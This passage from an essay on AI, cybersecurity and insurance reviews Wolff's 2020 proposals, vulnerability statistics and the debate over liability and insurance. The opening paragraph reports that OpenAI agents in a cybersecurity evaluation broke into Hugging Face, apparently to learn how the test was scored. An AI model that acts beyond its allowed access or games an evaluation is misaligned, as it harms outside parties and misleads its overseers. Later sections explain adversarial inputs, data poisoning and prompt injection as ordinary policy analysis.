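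In the other case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. No criminal was involved. The evaluation organisation METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In May, Wolff had mentioned AI tools that work against their own developers as a possible new kind of adversary, but she was "less pessimistic" than Heiding about where that would lead.

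In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which said that several organisations had disclosed failures of this kind. The signatories give two possible explanations, unpredictable models and ordinary carelessness about containing them, and ask for work on both. They expect later incidents to be far more damaging unless developers change their practices. That is a forecast, and the break-in is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than of rising losses.

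The number of known vulnerabilities has also grown rapidly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the year's total had passed 100,000. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that this was more than twice the 2025 total. It also cited VulnCheck's seemingly reassuring finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

But with the share of flaws exploited steady at 1.4%, attackers used roughly twice as many different flaws in 2026 as in 2025. About 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 were exploited, with six weeks of the year still to go. If that total was more than twice the 2025 total, then fewer than 50,000 flaws were recorded in 2025 and fewer than 700 were exploited.

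Google's figures are consistent with this. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported that Google found almost 100% growth in exploitations.

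Researchers at Cisco Talos, the network company's security research unit, found a smaller increase. Hinton (2026) reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. On those numbers, the exploited share fell by about a third. The two results probably differ largely because of what each organisation counts and how much proof it requires before adding a flaw. Both mean that attackers are using more flaws than a year ago.

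Talos also noted that attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws covered by Microsoft's October updates. That should temper alarm about the total, but it doesn't account for attacks that begin after the patch comes out. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, which is close to Wolff's guess.

It is less clear how much of the extra exploitation attackers' use of AI has caused. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. But the 1% applies to flaws known to have been found by AI, and criminals have no reason to disclose that they used AI to find a flaw.

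Public exploit code is a poor guide too. Peterson (2026) wrote in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. AI had increased the volume, but fake AI-written exploits were now common for well-known flaws. However, VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit code.

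Twice as many exploited flaws also doesn't necessarily mean twice as many victims or twice the losses, because a flaw may be used once against a single target or, if it is in a widely used product, can let attackers into thousands of companies. The FBI released its 2025 figures in April, so a comparable total for 2026 probably won't appear until next spring.

Even then, the total will be a poor measure of damage from break-ins. The FBI's $32 million figure for ransomware normally leaves out lost business, wages and repair costs, and some victims report no amount at all. Insurers' loss data is also patchy. Wolff's "I genuinely don't know" is still the right answer on total losses, and it may remain so for break-ins for some time.

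## How to secure AI systems, and whether liability and insurance help

In her 2020 Brookings policy brief, published two years before ChatGPT, Wolff asked how to protect AI systems themselves from attack. She thought this would matter more as companies came to rely on AI to detect break-ins, since an attacker who fooled the detector could get past it.

### Fooling a car about a stop sign

Her main example is a self-driving car. Someone who wants it to crash could hack its software and take over the driving, but that is hard to do remotely. It may be easier to paint graffiti on nearby stop signs so that the car's vision system no longer recognises them. The altered sign is an *adversarial input*, meaning one changed to make an AI system misread it. Researchers have also made AI systems completely misclassify digital images with alterations too subtle for the human eye to detect.

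An attacker can also corrupt training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes, which is called *data poisoning*. If someone labels pictures of stop signs as something else, a self-driving car trained on them may drive past a stop sign that nobody has altered. Wolff adds that even correctly labelled pictures can do harm if someone picks them selectively. Developers can check their training data, but they can't control what people paint on street signs.

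The training data may be worth stealing. It can include medical or other private records, and an attacker can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a particular record was among them. Wolff describes a trade-off in which defending a model against altered inputs can weaken the privacy of these records, and protecting the records can make the model easier to fool. Developers typically make a model resist altered images by training it to give the same answer to slight variations of each training picture. This ties the model more closely to those pictures, so someone probing it can tell more easily which ones it learned from. Wolff's source, a 2019 study by Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal, deals with adversarial inputs such as these altered images, so it is weaker support for the same trade-off with data poisoning, which she also mentions.

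Today's chatbots and agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the system will read, such as an email. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives this as one reason why insuring AI agents differs from ordinary cyber insurance.

### The remedies she proposed in 2020

By 2019, 27 governments had published AI plans or initiatives. Wolff found that many were mainly about funding research and economic growth, and that those dealing with security were vague. A French parliamentary report, for example, recognised that attackers could manipulate both inputs and training data, and called for greater "collective awareness".

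Wolff herself proposes that developers document what data a model uses, how they trained and tested it, and what results it produces. Auditors would use this record to test how well the model withstands deliberate attacks, and systems that passed would receive certificates so that buyers could identify them. She expected private companies to do much of the auditing. Governments could fund research and standards, and require certificates for the systems they buy. A developer that had not met the required standards would have to pay for the damage if someone poisoned its model, fooled it or extracted private data from it.

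Liability therefore came last and depended on the rest. A developer would know in advance what it had to do, and a court would mainly check whether it had done it. But Wolff didn't say how much graffiti a certified car should cope with, and without details like that a certificate may mean little.

Connecticut is now trying something similar. A 2026 state law, described in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, lets officials approve up to five outside organisations to certify AI companies. A certificate will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory insurance, since an insurer that misjudges a company's safety loses its own money. By 2025, Wolff had come to doubt that insurers would use that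 incentive well.

### Twenty years of cyber insurance

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. Its supporters thought the threat of lawsuits would make developers more careful. In a 2025 Lawfare article, Schwarcz and Wolff pointed out that companies would buy insurance against those lawsuits, so the effect would depend largely on how insurers behaved. The academic paper behind the article, subtitled *Lessons From Cybersecurity* and dated 27 August 2025, has the same main title as their later post for the Institute for Law & AI.

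The theory they attacked is reasonable, and Wolff explained its appeal in her EconoFact interview. Insurers helped to spread seat belts and smoke detectors. They see claims from many customers, so they can learn which precautions work, and they can change their requirements every year without waiting for Congress. She thinks this could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common, hard to hide and almost always reported to an insurer. It would work much less well for disinformation, where it is hard to tell who was harmed, how badly, or whether AI wrote the text.

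American officials once had the same hopes for cyber insurance. The government believed that insurers would spread good security practices faster than regulators could, and in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to make the market grow. The industry owed much of its growth to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents about breaches of their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies wanted insurance to cover the legal costs. In a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, those costs averaged $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

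The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did little to improve security. One reason was a lack of data on losses. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but usually not ransomware or espionage, and most didn't disclose those. Criminals also changed tactics, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers' own files were also incomplete. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because plaintiffs might obtain the record.

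Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones, because they relied mostly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection needs experts, and a customer who finds it intrusive can go to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which could keep them solvent even if they didn't know which customers were secure.

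Insurers also feared that a single failure would hit many customers at once. An insurer can limit its losses from a hurricane by selling policies in different regions, but companies in every region use Windows and Amazon's cloud services. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding attacks by foreign states.

In 2022, two decades after California's law, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The requirement had not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote their Institute for Law & AI post in October 2025.

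Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, often in a worse form. A victim may never learn that AI wrote the malware, and companies have little reason to publicise a chatbot's bad advice. Since most companies build on models from a few developers, a flaw in one model could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. They also cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no access controls on their AI systems. This may help the case for insurance, because it suggests that access controls are an obvious first thing for insurers to require. But it doesn't show how much the requirement would help, since many companies without a breach may also have lacked these controls.

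The history is strong evidence of how insurers set prices but weaker evidence of how insurance affected security, because neither article compares breaches at similar companies with and without insurance. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), gives insurers more credit, arguing that for years their requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But it accepts that insurers never built a good way to check whether customers met those requirements, so an insurer can persuade thousands of companies to buy a safeguard without knowing whether they have set it up properly.

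### How a premium can discourage security

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument depends on *risk-based pricing*, which means setting a premium by how well the customer controls its risk, not only by its size or sector. In an invented example that ignores the insurer's own costs and profit, a firm's insured losses average $150,000 a year, and spending $80,000 a year on security would cut them to $50,000. The spending is worthwhile overall because it prevents $100,000 of losses a year, but whether the firm gains depends on who would have paid for those losses.

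| The firm's insurance | What changes after it spends $80,000 | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its own losses fall by $100,000 | $20,000 better off |
| Premium follows risk | Its premium falls by $100,000 | $20,000 better off |
| Premium follows revenue | Its premium stays the same | $80,000 worse off |

In the last case the insurer gets the whole $100,000 benefit, and the firm has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Real firms have other reasons to invest in security, including deductibles and the risk of losing customers. If the spending also prevented more than $80,000 of uninsured losses, the firm would still save money.

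Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should turn to *ex ante regulation*, rules that require tests, audits or reports before harm occurs. They praise SB 53, which California passed in September 2025 after the veto of SB 1047. The law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. They admit that regulators, like insurers, will struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But a government can make every company report, whereas an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the customer.

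### Trout's reply

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied to them directly. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, and so has a stake in the argument, but completed the research before joining the company and without its funding.

Part of the reply is that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for vulnerabilities, sometimes with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could likewise test a customer's model by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests requiring companies to protect against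 prompt injection before they can get cover.

A requirement like this avoids the pricing problem. The hypothetical firm would spend the $80,000 even if its premium were based on revenue, because it could not get insurance otherwise. But the insurer would still need to know which protection works and check that the firm had installed it.

Trout also thinks crude premiums are useful because they rise with the size of the business, so a company that deploys its AI more widely pays more. Similarly, a driver who pays by the mile has a reason to drive less, though not to drive more carefully. Trout believes competition is pushing AI companies to deploy their models too fast, and that higher premiums would slow them down. But these premiums would slow a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size.

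For catastrophic risks, Trout wants the leading AI developers to form a mutual insurer, a non-profit owned by its customers. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival offering lower premiums. A mutual covering the whole industry would keep the benefit of that spending, and could borrow engineers from its members. Trout also wants governments to require each of these developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, and to bar it from using its own insurance company to meet the requirement.

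The example to follow is nuclear power, where American operators have a mutual insurer. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data. But reactors change slowly, and an AI insurer would have to make new estimates for new models every few months.

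The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither expects an insurance market on its own to make AI safe. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes protect customers from lawsuits without making those customers safer, and supports transparency laws like SB 53 as a remedy.

### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Businesses buy these policies to cover claims that they injured someone or damaged property. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broader exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. A narrower version, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The broad definition of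 generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-based learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses".

On 5 April Wolff said that most insurers had not excluded AI and that exclusion didn't seem to be the trend. Less than three weeks later, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Wolff may have been right about the policies then in force, because an insurer can get an exclusion approved without using it. But she seems to have misjudged the trend. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that commercial insurers had begun adding exclusions to their contracts.

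Meanwhile, a few specialists were selling the cover that others were withdrawing. In June, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a $50 million product from Trout's employer, tied to an audit under the company's own standard. CSIS puts the upper limit for specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors and publishers.

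This partly supports Trout. The reply said that exclusions would create openings for specialists, and a policy that depends on an audit is the kind of bargain Trout wants. But these policies are small, and many of the large insurers that could have set conditions for AI cover are refusing to offer it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to fill the gap, as it has for other new kinds of liability. They may be right, but Schwarcz and Wolff's objection would still apply if insurers priced that cover by revenue.

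With an exclusion, the hypothetical firm bears its own losses, as in the first row of the table, so it has a reason to spend the $80,000. This works only for losses the firm could afford to pay. If a small company faces a claim for a hundred times its assets, it goes bankrupt and most of the victims' losses go unpaid, so the threat of an even larger claim gives it no further reason to be careful.

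### Requiring tools like Mythos

Wolff was more hopeful about insurers in her May 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She said none of us would have smoke detectors if our insurers didn't require them. Similarly, insurers could require software developers to run a tool like Mythos Preview and patch everything it finds. She also raised the possibility of making developers liable if they failed to use such tools and left in a vulnerability the tools could have caught.

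This would make it easier to decide what to require, and somewhat easier to check that it was done. An instruction to run a particular tool and fix what it finds is much clearer than an instruction to have good security. A record of the scan and the patches is also better evidence than a ticked box on a questionnaire.

Insurers would still lack loss data. A scan can count a company's vulnerabilities, but it can't predict how often criminals will use them or what the damage will cost. The insurer could impose a condition but would still have no reliable way to set the premium, and a rival could attract its customers by leaving the condition out. The danger of one failure hitting many customers might even grow, because if every developer used the same tool, a flaw it missed could remain in all their products.

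A requirement to patch everything would also be hard to meet, since most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing still have no patch. It would do little for the self-driving car in the 2020 brief, because software with no bugs can still misread a stop sign covered in graffiti.

Wolff's May 2026 proposal is more favourable to insurers than the 2025 articles, but it isn't a simple reversal. In 2020 she wanted developers to be liable if they failed to meet an existing standard. In 2025 she and Schwarcz criticised plans to impose liability first and rely on insurers to work out the standard. In the May proposal she again tied liability to a specific duty, and thought a new tool might finally give insurers something definite to require. She presented this as an approach that might work. A month earlier she had said that governments should not wait and leave private companies to work out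 AI's risks.

Courts would still have to decide what a tool "could have caught". A model may find a flaw that one released a few months earlier missed, and a longer, more expensive search may find more than a short one. For the rule to be fair, somebody would have to write and maintain a standard that specifies which tool a developer should use, how much searching is enough, and how soon to search again with a newer model.
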